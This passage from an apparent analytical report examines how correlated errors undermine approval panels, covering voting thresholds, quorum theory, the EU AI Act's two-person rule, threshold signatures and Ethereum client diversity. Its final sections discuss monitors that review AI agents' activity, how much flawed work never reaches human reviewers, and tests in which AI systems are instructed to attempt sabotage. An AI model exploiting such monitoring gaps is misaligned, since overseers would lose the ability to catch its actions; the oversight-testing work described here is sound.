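### Errors shared in one direction

Reviewers may make the same mistakes on harmful payments but not on acceptable ones, or the reverse. An out-of-date directory that still lists a closed account can lead everyone to approve a payment to it. A fraud filter that marks every new supplier as suspicious can lead everyone to refuse acceptable payments without causing them to miss the same harmful ones.

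The table shows how each kind of sharing affects three reviewers who all use the console. A shared fault affects 2% of the harmful payments, 2% of the acceptable ones, or both, and each reviewer's overall error rates stay at 10% and 5%. The last column shows how much a harmful payment must cost before a 3-of-3 rule is cheaper than a 2-of-3 rule.

| Errors that reviewers share | Harmful allowed, 2 of 3 | Harmful allowed, 3 of 3 | Acceptable blocked, 2 of 3 | Acceptable blocked, 3 of 3 | Unanimity is cheaper above |
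|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 14.3% | £250,000 |
| Misses only | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 14.3% | £376,000 |
| Refusals only | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 10.7% | £157,000 |
| Both | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10.7% | £235,000 |

Requiring unanimous approval is less worthwhile when reviewers miss the same bad payments, as the earlier calculation suggested, but more worthwhile when they wrongly refuse the same good ones. A single refusal blocks a payment under this rule, so the rule blocks fewer good payments when the mistaken refusals overlap. If both kinds of error are shared to this extent, the two effects nearly cancel, and a company that assumed independence would choose almost the right threshold but badly underestimate its false approvals.

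In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) added this kind of sharing to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Each reviewer's verdict depends partly on a random component common to the whole panel, and that component can have more influence on harmful cases than on acceptable ones. They then tested the model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations from half of the items, used these estimates to choose thresholds, and measured the losses on the other half.

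They scored each rule by the percentage of acceptable items it rejected plus κ times the percentage of harmful items it accepted. Majority rule scored 60.25 on average. Choosing the threshold from the costs and the individual error rates, as if errors were independent, reduced the score to 52.50, and accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. So over 80% of the improvement came from considering the costs, even though the two methods chose different thresholds in about 41% of cases. The voters were all AI models answering test questions, and people's errors may not follow the same pattern. Still, a company that has never estimated what a false block costs should probably do so before measuring correlations.

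### When a unanimous vote is weaker evidence

Li and Hai show that a 5–0 vote may be no better evidence than a 4–1 vote if reviewers share more errors on harmful cases than on acceptable ones.

Suppose five reviewers use the console that misleads everyone on 2% of harmful payments, and they refuse acceptable payments independently. All five approve 77% of acceptable payments and 2% of harmful ones, so a 5–0 vote is about 39 times as likely for an acceptable payment as for a harmful one. Exactly four approve 20% of acceptable payments but only 0.02% of harmful ones. A 4–1 vote is therefore about 1,000 times as likely for an acceptable payment, because the one refusal shows that the console did not mislead everyone.

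This result depends on the fault always misleading every reviewer. If it misled each reviewer 95% of the time, it could also produce a 4–1 vote, and a 4–1 vote and a unanimous vote would each be about 50 times as likely for an acceptable payment as for an unacceptable one. With only three reviewers, a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote even if the fault always misleads them.

The company can check a sample of unanimously approved payments against a record that doesn't pass through the console. This is better than blocking every unanimously approved payment, which would stop most acceptable payments and might lead reviewers to object at random to get payments through.

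### Listing who can fail together

An approval threshold treats all reviewers as interchangeable. Computer scientists dropped that assumption decades ago for servers that hold copies of the same data. Some of these servers may fail in arbitrary ways, including by returning a plausible wrong answer, so a program has to decide which answers to trust. Designers usually assume that no more than a certain number of servers fail. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) uses a more general assumption: the designer lists sets of servers that may fail together, and all the faulty servers belong to a single listed set. For example, five servers in one building might form one set, and a single server elsewhere might form another.

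For a review panel, the list comes from the payment-tracing exercise. If a shared component can mislead the reviewers who rely on it, an action should need approval from at least one reviewer who does not rely on that component. Flavio Junqueira and Keith Marzullo, who studied dependent failures in distributed systems, used the term "core" for a smallest group that is certain to include a working member. On a review panel, a core would be a smallest group in which no single listed fault can mislead every member.

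Suppose a company has six reviewers, with three on console A, two on console B and one on console C. It wants to block harmful actions even if one console shows its reviewers misleading information, and to keep working if any one console is down. No approval threshold does both. The threshold must be at least four, or the three reviewers on console A could approve a harmful action by themselves, but it can be no more than three, or nothing could be approved while console A was down. Requiring approvals from at least two different consoles meets both goals.

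For some panels, no approval rule can both keep working when a console is down and stop a misleading console from getting an action approved. Suppose four reviewers use console A and the other two use console B. The four on console A must be able to approve an action by themselves when console B is down, but their approvals must not be enough when console A is misleading. The panel can't tell these situations apart from the approvals alone, so it has to give up one of these aims. The same conflict arises whenever one fault can mislead some of the reviewers and another fault can stop all the others from reviewing.

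The payments panel is even worse off because several of its components can each mislead all three reviewers. One set therefore includes the entire panel, and no approval rule can protect the company until it changes those components.

The list is accurate only if the company knows what its reviewers share. If the three consoles all read the same supplier file, the correct list has a set containing all six reviewers, and a rule based on consoles gives false assurance. Under Malkhi and Reiter's assumption, the designer must also list any combination of faults that might occur together, such as faults caused by an update that reaches two consoles.

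*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that, in a test of automated monitors, a rule that counts evidence sources blocked fewer correct payments than one that counts votes, at equal safety. The test did not include human panels.

### Six reviewers on three consoles

Unlike the servers in this theory, people often make mistakes even when nothing they use is faulty. An approval rule that guards only against the listed faults can therefore be much too lax.

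Suppose six reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and four of them use console A. If a fault in the console hides a harmful action from all four, their approvals are enough to pass it under a 4-of-6 rule. Under a 5-of-6 rule, it passes only if at least one of the other two reviewers also misses it, which happens 19% of the time if they err independently.

Now put two reviewers on each of three consoles. If console A is misleading, its two reviewers approve the harmful action, and a 4-of-6 rule needs two more approvals from the other four:

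1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052

A rule could instead require both reviewers on at least two consoles to approve. Console A already supplies one pair, so the action goes ahead if both reviewers on console B err, or both on console C, or all four:

1 − (1 − 0.1²)² = 0.020

The table compares these rules with two others. It assumes that at most one console is faulty at a time, that a misleading console deceives both of its reviewers, and that all other errors are independent. If a console is down, its reviewers cannot vote, and the system counts them as not approving.

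| Approval rule | Harmful allowed, all consoles working | Harmful allowed, one console misleading | Acceptable blocked, all consoles working | Acceptable blocked, one console down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer on each of at least two consoles | 9.5% | 34.4% | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| Any 4 of 6 | 0.13% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 18.5% |
| Both reviewers on at least two consoles | 0.03% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 18.5% |
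| Any 5 of 6 | 0.006% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 100% |

The rule that requires approval from only one reviewer on each of two consoles follows directly from the theory, but it would be a very poor choice for reviewers with a 10% miss rate. If one console is misleading, one careless reviewer on either of the others is enough to let a harmful action through.

Requiring both reviewers on two consoles to approve allows less than half as many harmful actions as the 4-of-6 rule when a console is misleading, but it blocks about twelve times as many acceptable actions when all the consoles work. Two refusals block an action under the two-console rule if they come from different consoles, but never under the 4-of-6 rule.

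A plain 5-of-6 rule protects even better than the two-console rule against a misleading console, with only slightly more false blocks. The two-console rule's main advantage is that it keeps working when a console is down. Suppose one console or another misleads its reviewers on 2% of harmful actions, and one is down 1% of the time. With the same costs and share of harmful cases as in the payments example, the 4-of-6 rule is the cheapest of the three if a harmful action costs less than about £760,000, the two-console rule from there to about £1.3 million, and the 5-of-6 rule above that. If consoles were never down, the two-console rule would not be the cheapest at any cost.

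A company could also use the 5-of-6 rule but let the remaining four reviewers approve an action unanimously while a console is down. This avoids the stoppage, and four unanimous approvals are still hard to get for a harmful action. The system must then distinguish a missing vote from a refusal. Otherwise, refusals from both reviewers on the same console could be mistaken for an outage.

All of these rules are less safe when some harmful actions are harder to catch than others. Suppose the 10% miss rate comes from the earlier mix, in which a fifth of harmful actions fool each reviewer half the time. When one console is misleading, the 4-of-6 rule then allows 13.8% of harmful actions, the two-console rule 8.8% and the 5-of-6 rule 6.3%. The rules stay in the same order, but their relative advantages shrink.

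### Two-person verification in the EU AI Act

Few laws set an approval threshold for the use of AI. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets one for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing a face in camera footage with a database. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's provider must build in measures that ensure this or specify measures for the organisation to put in place. The requirement doesn't extend to other high-risk systems, and it would not apply to an agent that proposes payments.

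It also applies only to matches. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which protects a person whom the system has wrongly identified, but nobody has to check when the system fails to recognise somebody.

Read literally, the text requires two confirmations (k) but doesn't limit the number of reviewers (n). An organisation could show a match to five people and act once any two had confirmed it. If each independently confirmed 10% of false matches, 8.1% of false matches would receive at least two confirmations, compared with 1% if only two people reviewed each match and both had to agree. A regulator might well object to this, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out, so an organisation should decide beforehand that one refusal is enough to stop action.

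The Act's Recital 73 explains what lawmakers intended. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The verification should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic entries in the system's logs can be a sufficient record of it. Article 12(3) separately requires those logs to identify the people who verified a result, the database searched, and the input that led to the match.

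Such a log can show that two named people confirmed a match without showing whether one of them saw the other's verdict first, what each looked at, or how long they took. The system that produced the match also produces the log, so a fault in that system could affect both.

Neither Article 14(5) nor Recital 73 addresses shared tools. Two people could apparently comply while looking at the same match and similarity score on the same screen. The word "separately" requires two acts of verification, but the text doesn't define how independent they must be. In the Mayfield case, Massey compared the fingerprints himself, but he already knew that Green had declared a match. It is unclear whether that would count as separate verification under the Act. Article 14(4) does require that reviewers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which gives some protection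 against bias but none against a wrong image or a corrupted database.

The requirement may be so thin because anything more is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take many resources and must be repeated in different settings. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see whether an organisation has assigned and trained its overseers but can't easily see whether they can catch an error. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the same limitation applies to any record of only two names and two times. An organisation can make its records more informative by logging which evidence sources each person opened and hiding the first verdict until the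 second person has voted.

The two-person requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself. Still, authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of remote identification, and they can do great harm by acting on a false match.

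Article 14(5) and the other rules for this category of high-risk system will take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It generally exempts systems already on the market or in use before the December 2027 date unless their design changes significantly on or after it. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private company's existing system has no such deadline.

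## Separating tools, records and operators

If a single fault can mislead all three reviewers, no approval rule can protect the payments panel, so the company has to give Alice, Ben and Carla some components of their own. This is separation of trust, but neither that term nor the related "distributed trust" has a settled definition. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses "distributed trust" for a system run by several parties that stays secure as long as attackers independently compromise no more than a set number of them. *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* (2023) uses it when discussing blockchains, where computers whose operators don't trust one another maintain a shared record by following fixed rules. If one company hosted all those computers, they could still follow the rules, but an intruder at that company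 might compromise them all. Anyone buying a "distributed trust" product therefore needs to know what it divides and who holds each part.

### Two keys and two jobs

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One was separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. If different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Another was least common mechanism, which means minimising the machinery that all users depend on. A panel that votes through one console has two or more keys, but all its members depend on that console, so the arrangement follows separation of privilege but not least common mechanism.

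In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duty, a rule from accounting, to computer security. A business splits a purchase into steps, such as placing the order, recording the delivery and paying the invoice, and gives the steps to different people. The rule can apply to each transaction separately. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and write cheques for others, as long as he never writes a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

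Clark and Wilson wanted the computer's records to match the outside world. Separating jobs helps with this because people in different jobs see different evidence. For example, the person who records a delivery has seen the boxes. Three reviewers who do the same job on the same screen satisfy a 3-of-3 approval rule without bringing in different evidence.

### What a threshold signature proves

A company can enforce an approval threshold with cryptography instead of relying on a program to count votes. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, which anyone can check with a matching public key. A threshold signature divides the secret key among several devices, so that only k of them together can sign. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one common method works like this:

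1. **Setup.** The reviewers' devices jointly create a secret key that none of them ever holds. Each gets a share, which is a point on a line. If the line is y = 5 + 3x, the key is 5 (the value at x = 0) and the shares are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock's.
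2. **Fingerprint.** Each device reduces the payment instruction to a short number, H, that in practice no other instruction will produce.
3. **Partial signatures.** Alice's device multiplies H by its share to get 8H, and Ben's gets 11H. The type of arithmetic makes it infeasible to work back from 8H to 8.
4. **Combination.** Anyone can now calculate 2 × 8H − 11H = 5H, the signature that the whole key would have produced.
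5. **Check.** The bank tests 5H against the public key and the payment instruction.

For a 3-of-3 rule the devices use a curve that takes three points to determine.

If the mathematics is sound and nobody copied the shares, the bank knows that at least two shares were used to sign this exact instruction, though usually not which ones. It also can't tell whether two people read the instruction, or whether Ben signed only because Alice had. A device produces the same partial signature whether its owner telephoned the supplier, glanced at the screen or lent the device to a colleague. If the console displays one payment and sends the devices another, the signature is valid for the payment that nobody saw, as happened at Bybit.

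The setup needs scrutiny too. Dauterman and colleagues surveyed companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers and split the signing keys among secure devices. At each company, one firm installed and maintained all the devices, and customers could not check that it had split the keys.

In *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, Porechna (2026) proposes separating two functions that a threshold signature combines, showing who approved and showing that enough people approved. Each approver signs with an ordinary signature, which identifies them. The approvers also use shares of other secrets to produce a "seal", a number tied to one operation that at least k approvers are needed to compute. The operation must pass checks of both the signatures and the seal. The immediate motive is that some signatures designed to resist quantum computers are very hard to produce jointly.

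Many custody systems already collect ordinary signatures and use a program to count them. A thief with k signing keys can get past that program, but under Porechna's design the thief would also need the shares. This protection depends on storing the keys and shares apart, since breaking into a laptop that holds both would expose both. Knowing who signed also lets a company apply a rule such as "two approvals, including Carla's", which a plain threshold signature can't support. Neither check establishes what Carla saw before she signed.

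### What to separate first

If a panel's main worry is that reviewers will be misled, separating the evidence they read is probably most useful. If Carla confirms account numbers by telephoning suppliers, an outdated directory no longer misleads the whole panel. She must take the telephone number from the signed contract, because a forged invoice may carry a forged number. Her call doesn't protect the company from a later fault in the payment program, which could send the money to a different account even after the supplier confirms the number.

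If someone else writes a second console for displaying the evidence, a fault in one program can't hide the same warning from every reviewer. The second console doesn't correct a wrong record that both consoles read, or an omission by an AI assistant that both use.

A separate confirmation device guards against the bank carrying out a different payment from the one reviewers approved. It must take the details from the instruction the bank will execute and show them in a form the reviewer can read. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trusted device outside the local system is necessary for approval to hold when that system is untrustworthy. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover whether the person understands the request or approves it without thinking. A device also can't detect that an accurately described payment is fraudulent.

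The timing of the confirmation also matters. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for deciding whether to authorise each of an agent's actions as it arises, instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start. In the payments example, this means attaching the approval to one account number and one amount, so that a later lookup can't change either.

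Separate hosting mainly protects against outages. If one cloud provider fails, reviewers on another can still vote, although under a 3-of-3 rule the decision must wait for the missing reviewer. Both hosts may still run the same faulty program.

Separate administrators prevent one person's mistake or one stolen password from altering every console at once. They don't protect the panel from a bad update that both administrators install in good faith. Installing each update on one console a few days before the other would give the company a chance to notice a problem, but the second console would go without any security fixes in the update for those days.

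Giving reviewers separate employers comes last. It removes pressure from a shared manager but doesn't stop reviewers from relying on the same record, as the Horizon prosecutions showed. An outside reviewer's independence may also depend on who pays them.

This order is a judgement based on the kinds of fault that mislead reviewers, and no experiment has compared the six. A company that worries more about a dishonest insider than about wrong records should probably put the administrator first.

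The benefits also depend on how many shared components remain. With the four shared faults estimated earlier, each affecting 0.5% of harmful payments, a 3-of-3 panel approves 2.04% of these payments. This falls to 1.59% if Carla stops relying on the directory, 1.15% if she also stops using the log pipeline, 0.70% if she also stops using the console, and 0.26% if she also stops using the checklist. Each step prevents about the same number of false approvals, but a company that stops after the first still allows six times as many as one that completes all four. It is therefore worth looking for a method that bypasses several components at once.

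### Servers that one developer controls

Dauterman and colleagues describe an app that backs up its users' secret keys. The developer splits each key into shares and stores them on separate servers, so that a thief who breaks into one server learns nothing. Even if the developer rents the servers from different cloud providers, it still administers all of them, so an intruder with the developer's credentials can collect every share.

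Servers are closer to independent when different organisations run them on different clouds and hardware. Mozilla did something like this to gather usage statistics from its Firefox browser without seeing any individual's data. It runs one server, and the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, runs the other. Such arrangements take a lot of coordination. When Meta built a similar system with its advertisers, adding each one initially took months. Some projects avoid this work by renting ready-made nodes, the computers that maintain a shared ledger, from an infrastructure company, but an attacker who compromises that company may then control a large fraction of the nodes.

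Dauterman and colleagues propose a compromise in which one developer can set up the servers but users can audit them. Each server beyond the developer's own runs on secure hardware that reports a fingerprint of its current program and keeps a permanent list of earlier ones. Users compare the fingerprints across servers and against the published program. In a prototype, the extra protection increased the time to produce one share of a threshold signature from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds, which no human reviewer would notice.

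The audit can detect a server running a different program from the others, but matching fingerprints also mean that every server has the same bugs. Dauterman and colleagues don't claim to protect against these bugs, and suggest writing separate programs or mathematically proving the program correct. They also recommend secure hardware from several manufacturers, although there are so few that a large system would have to use some of them more than once.

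If the payments company ran three copies of its console on three clouds, it might detect tampering with one copy, but not a programming error common to all three.

### Different programs on the Ethereum network

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the cryptocurrency ether, is a large-scale test of using separately written programs for the same job. Its validators are participants who deposit ether for the right to vote on which transactions enter the ledger. Each validator depends on two kinds of program, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles the voting. Several independent teams write clients of each kind to the same specification.

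Ethereum makes a result final only when validators holding two-thirds of the deposited ether support it. If a client serving more than a third of validators by deposit crashes, the network can't finalise anything until they recover. If a client serving more than two-thirds has a bug, those validators can finalise an invalid ledger. Coinlive reports that the developers of Prysm, a consensus client, pointed out these two thresholds after their own client failed.

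The failure came on 4 December 2025, the day after a network upgrade called Fusaka. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that nearly all computers running Prysm exhausted their resources while processing certain votes. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 opportunities to add a block of transactions, and participation fell as low as 75%. Coinlive says the developers had put the faulty code on a test network a month earlier, but the conditions that triggered the fault had not occurred there.

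Participation stayed above two-thirds because most validators were using clients other than Prysm. The Ethereum website's *Client diversity* (2025) put Prysm's share at about 31% that October. Lighthouse, the most popular consensus client, had about 43%, so the same fault in Lighthouse could well have stopped the network from finalising.

Validators don't seem to have spread out across clients after this, although they had an obvious reason to. A reader commenting on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, an analysis on the forum of the research company Flashbots, observed that few validators changed clients after the outage. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* showed Lighthouse on 55% of consensus nodes in mid-2026 and Prysm on 21%. These figures count computers, and one computer can serve many validators or none, so Lighthouse's share of the votes may differ.

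Execution clients have become more varied. In 2024, a fault in the Nethermind client took about 8% of validators offline. At the time, 84% of validators used a rival client, Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*, so a serious fault in Geth could have been disastrous. By mid-2026, Ethernodes found Geth on about 40% of execution nodes, Nethermind on 27% and Reth on 15%. This is a large change, even though the earlier figure counts validators and the later one counts nodes.

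Ethereum's experience is good evidence that using different programs can turn a total outage into a partial one. It is weaker evidence about faults that mislead, because the Prysm fault mainly stopped validators from voting. All the clients also follow one specification, which can lead separate programmers into the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson found. Validators calculate exact answers, so if two of them disagree about whether a block is valid, something is wrong, whereas Alice and Carla may disagree about an invoice even if all their tools work.

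### What separation costs

The most obvious objection to separation is that it makes systems harder to build and run. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes a system that ISRG worked on with Apple, Google and two other organisations to gather statistics about COVID-19 exposure alerts. The data was split between servers on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and a program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times to read data on Google's. Each part of that arrangement was another place where the engineers could introduce a security hole. Tests were also hard to organise because the organisations had no common release process.

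Some of these costs have since fallen. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that ISRG's successor service has handled more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, using ordinary cloud servers. Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest problem was finding an independent party willing to run the second server, which ISRG now does as a service. Specialists can also run different programs side by side. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* quotes an Ethereum operator that uses five execution clients and six consensus clients, though LambdaClass makes one of the five and so has an interest in the practice. A payments panel can avoid most of this expense because Carla's telephone call needs no second server.

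Separate systems also give the company more to secure, because each additional program can have its own faults. *Fusaka Client Bugs post mainnet*, which developers compiled after the Fusaka upgrade, lists faults in several different programs. Whether separation makes a panel less reliable depends on its approval rule. If each console is down 1% of the time, voting on one shared console stops 1% of the time. With three consoles that fail independently, voting stops about 3% of the time under a 3-of-3 rule, but only about 0.03% of the time under a 2-of-3 rule. Separation increases the risk of a leak under any rule, because each of the three consoles can expose the payment records.

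Different versions of a program may also disagree when nothing is wrong with the case. BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for Ethereum, relied on a component that lacked a correction needed for a change to the network's settings. For about 55 minutes on 9 December 2025, the network rejected all but three of the blocks BuilderNet produced, according to BuilderNet's incident report (2025). Similarly, an outdated console on a payments panel could make Ben refuse acceptable payments.

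Such disagreements are inconvenient, but they can reveal a fault. BuilderNet's alarms went off two minutes after the change because other computers were checking its work with different software. If every computer had lacked the correction, they would all have agreed on the wrong calculation. The payments company can get the same benefit if it investigates differences between consoles instead of just asking Ben to change his vote.

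The objection about expertise is harder to answer. If three reviewers each use a different tool, each tool has only one experienced user. Nobody else is likely to notice when she misreads it or be able to cover for her when she is ill. Concentrating on one tool also strains people, since *Client diversity* notes that a dominant program puts a heavy burden on a small development team. But knowing this does little to help a company with only three reviewers.

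A reviewer who switches to a separate method can reduce the panel's false approvals even if she misses more harmful payments herself. Suppose Carla no longer uses any of the four shared components, and her miss rate rises because her new method is unfamiliar. Alice and Ben both miss the same 2.64% of harmful payments, so Carla could miss 77% of harmful payments before the panel allowed more than the 2.04% it allowed when all three reviewers shared all four components. The margin is narrower if she finds the same payments hard as they do.

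False blocks are a more serious concern. If Carla's inexperience raises the share of acceptable payments she refuses from 5% to 10%, the 3-of-3 panel blocks about 4,500 more acceptable payments out of every 100,000. At £5 each, that costs over £22,000 a year. The company should therefore keep her separate method simple, use it on the payments where it matters most, and train a deputy in it.

### A choice for three reviewers on a small budget

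If the company had about £15,000 a year to spend, it probably could not afford any one of a second console, another cloud account or an outside reviewer, and none of these would correct the commercial directory.

The cheapest useful change is to give Carla a separate way to check payments to new or changed account numbers. The payment program first enters each payment at the bank as pending. Carla reads the account number and amount in the bank's app, on a phone the company's administrator doesn't control. She opens the supplier's original invoice, then calls the supplier on the number in the signed contract. The company should identify new account numbers from the bank's list of past payees, because the nightly update may already have changed the supplier file.

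This gives Carla separate evidence, a separate display and a view of what the bank will execute. If 2,000 payments a year need a call, and each call takes ten minutes of her time at £30 an hour, the calls cost £10,000 a year. She no longer relies on the directory, the log pipeline or the console for these payments, so if all the harmful payments are among them, the panel's false-approval rate falls from 2.04% to 0.70%. With ten harmful payments a year, the calls are worth making if a harmful payment costs more than about £75,000, or about £150,000 if only half of the harmful payments involve a new account number. In the earlier example, unanimous approval made sense only for losses well over £150,000, so a company that has good reason to use a 3-of-3 rule should also make the calls.

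Someone who didn't write the existing checklist should write Carla's instructions, which might take a day and would bring the rate down to 0.26%. The remaining money can go to repairs. The selection rule should convert currencies before it compares amounts, and the payment program should stop looking up account numbers after approval. The outage alarm should run on a different provider from the console, and any change to the console should need a second person's agreement.

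Alice and Ben can keep sharing the console, the cloud account and the administrator. Giving Ben a third method, independent of Alice's and Carla's, would lower the rate from 0.26% to 0.10% at best. If it also cost £10,000 a year, it would pay for itself only when a harmful payment cost more than about £600,000.

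## Testing whether reviewers fail independently

Once Carla starts telephoning suppliers, the company will want to know whether its three reviewers now fail independently. Their rate of agreement is a poor guide, because reviewers agree both when they are right and when the same fault has misled them all. Reviewers who often disagree may also still miss the same harmful payments.

### What an agreement statistic measures

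The usual measure of agreement is kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that would arise if reviewers handed out their usual proportions of verdicts at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose half the payments in a test are harmful, and two independent reviewers each approve 10% of the harmful payments and refuse 5% of the acceptable ones. They agree on 86% of payments, against 50% by chance, so κ is 0.72. If a console fault makes both reviewers approve the same 2% of harmful payments, but their individual error rates stay the same, κ rises only to 0.76. Under a rule that requires three reviewers to approve, the same fault affecting all three makes false approvals about twenty times as common.

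The mix of cases also affects κ. In the company's ordinary business, where one payment in 10,000 is harmful, the same two independent reviewers would have a κ close to zero, because nearly all their refusals would be false blocks, and one reviewer's false blocks are unrelated to the other's.

Disagreement between reviewers doesn't show that they fail independently, either. Suppose Alice and Ben notice the same warning signs, but Ben needs more of them before he refuses a payment. Alice misses 5% of harmful payments, and Ben misses 20%, including all the ones Alice misses. They disagree on 15% of harmful payments, but they both miss 5%, which is five times the 1% expected if they failed independently.

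In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured agreement among three reviewers, all language-model personas: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They sorted 125 actions that AI agents might take, such as installing software or deploying code, into safe, needing approval, and blocked. Many of the actions were deliberately hard to judge. Overall κ was 0.52, which Turan calls moderate, and pairwise κ ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. Because the reviewers were not people, these figures are at best a rough guide to how much human reviewers would agree.

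Much of the disagreement came from differences in how cautious the personas were. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so they must have disagreed on at least 42 actions even if they noticed the same dangers. A κ of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the three personas would make different mistakes. Whether they would depends on how many dangerous actions all three called safe, and κ combines those cases with every other kind of agreement.

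Turan concludes that many of these actions have no single right answer. The reference labels were Turan's own judgements, and the personas' majority verdict matched them 74% of the time. This is a problem for testing because a seeded case needs a right answer. If three reviewers approve an action that a sensible expert would also approve, the tester will record a difference of opinion as a joint miss. Someone outside the panel should check each seeded case and remove the contested ones, though this makes the test somewhat easier than real work.

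### Where to insert seeded cases

A seeded case tests only the components it passes through. Suppose the log pipeline drops the fraud warning from 2% of harmful payments, and all three reviewers approve every payment that has lost its warning. Each reviewer independently misses 8.2% of the harmful payments that keep their warnings. If the tester places seeded payments directly in the review queue, with their warnings attached, all three reviewers will miss about 0.05% of them (0.082³). The true joint miss rate is 2.05%, nearly forty times as high. Seeding more payments in the same way would make the 0.05% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

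If the tester enters 500 test cases where real invoices arrive, the cases can lose their warnings as real payments do, and would produce about ten joint misses. Entering another 500 directly into the queue helps locate the fault. If only the first group produces joint misses, the cause probably lies upstream of the queue.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose upstream seeding for AI developers, whose automated monitors check agents' activity and pass a small part of it to people. The tester would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, across all the agents' activity and count the share that neither monitors nor people catch. They report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review only about 50. Giving flawed work directly to those people would measure their skill, but not how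 much flawed work never reaches them.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test like this for the human reviewers. Anthropic reported that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Upstream seeding is more trouble than adding cases to a queue. A fictitious invoice leaves entries in the accounts and the supplier file, which someone has to remove. The company might also pay the invoice, so it should name an account the company owns. Someone outside the panel should also hold the list of seeded payments and stop them at the bank.

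An AI agent's harmful action may be irreversible, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends testing in an isolated environment that mirrors the real one, with AI systems instructed to attempt sabotage. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate and cautions that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

### Hiding the cases and recording the results

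Reviewers should know that the company seeds cases but not which cases are seeded. Seeded cases need to vary as real ones do, arrive at ordinary times and carry no telltale reference numbers. Ghanem recommends keeping the set secret and changing it regularly, because anyone who learns it can prepare for it. In a panel test, the company also needs to withhold the answers until everyone has voted, because the first reviewer to learn that a case was seeded may warn the others.

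Reviewers will probably still perform better in the test than in ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. People also catch a smaller share of harmful cases when those cases are rare, and seeding makes them more common. If the company adds 3,000 seeded harmful payments to a year's 100,000 payments, harmful ones become about 300 times as common. This may usefully keep reviewers alert, but the measured miss rate may not hold after the seeding stops.

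For each case, the company should record the versions of the shared software, each reviewer's verdict and the evidence sources each reviewer opened. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends measuring correct rejections, decision time and workload, and warns that a high approval rate alone doesn't show informed oversight. Ghanem adds matched cases that contain no flaw. Without them, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

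Workload is worth recording partly because the test adds to it. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. Sending every action to this reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending only 64 to 72% of all actions. Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people, but it is a good reason to seed a few cases each day instead of hundreds in a week.

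### Threat images in airport screening

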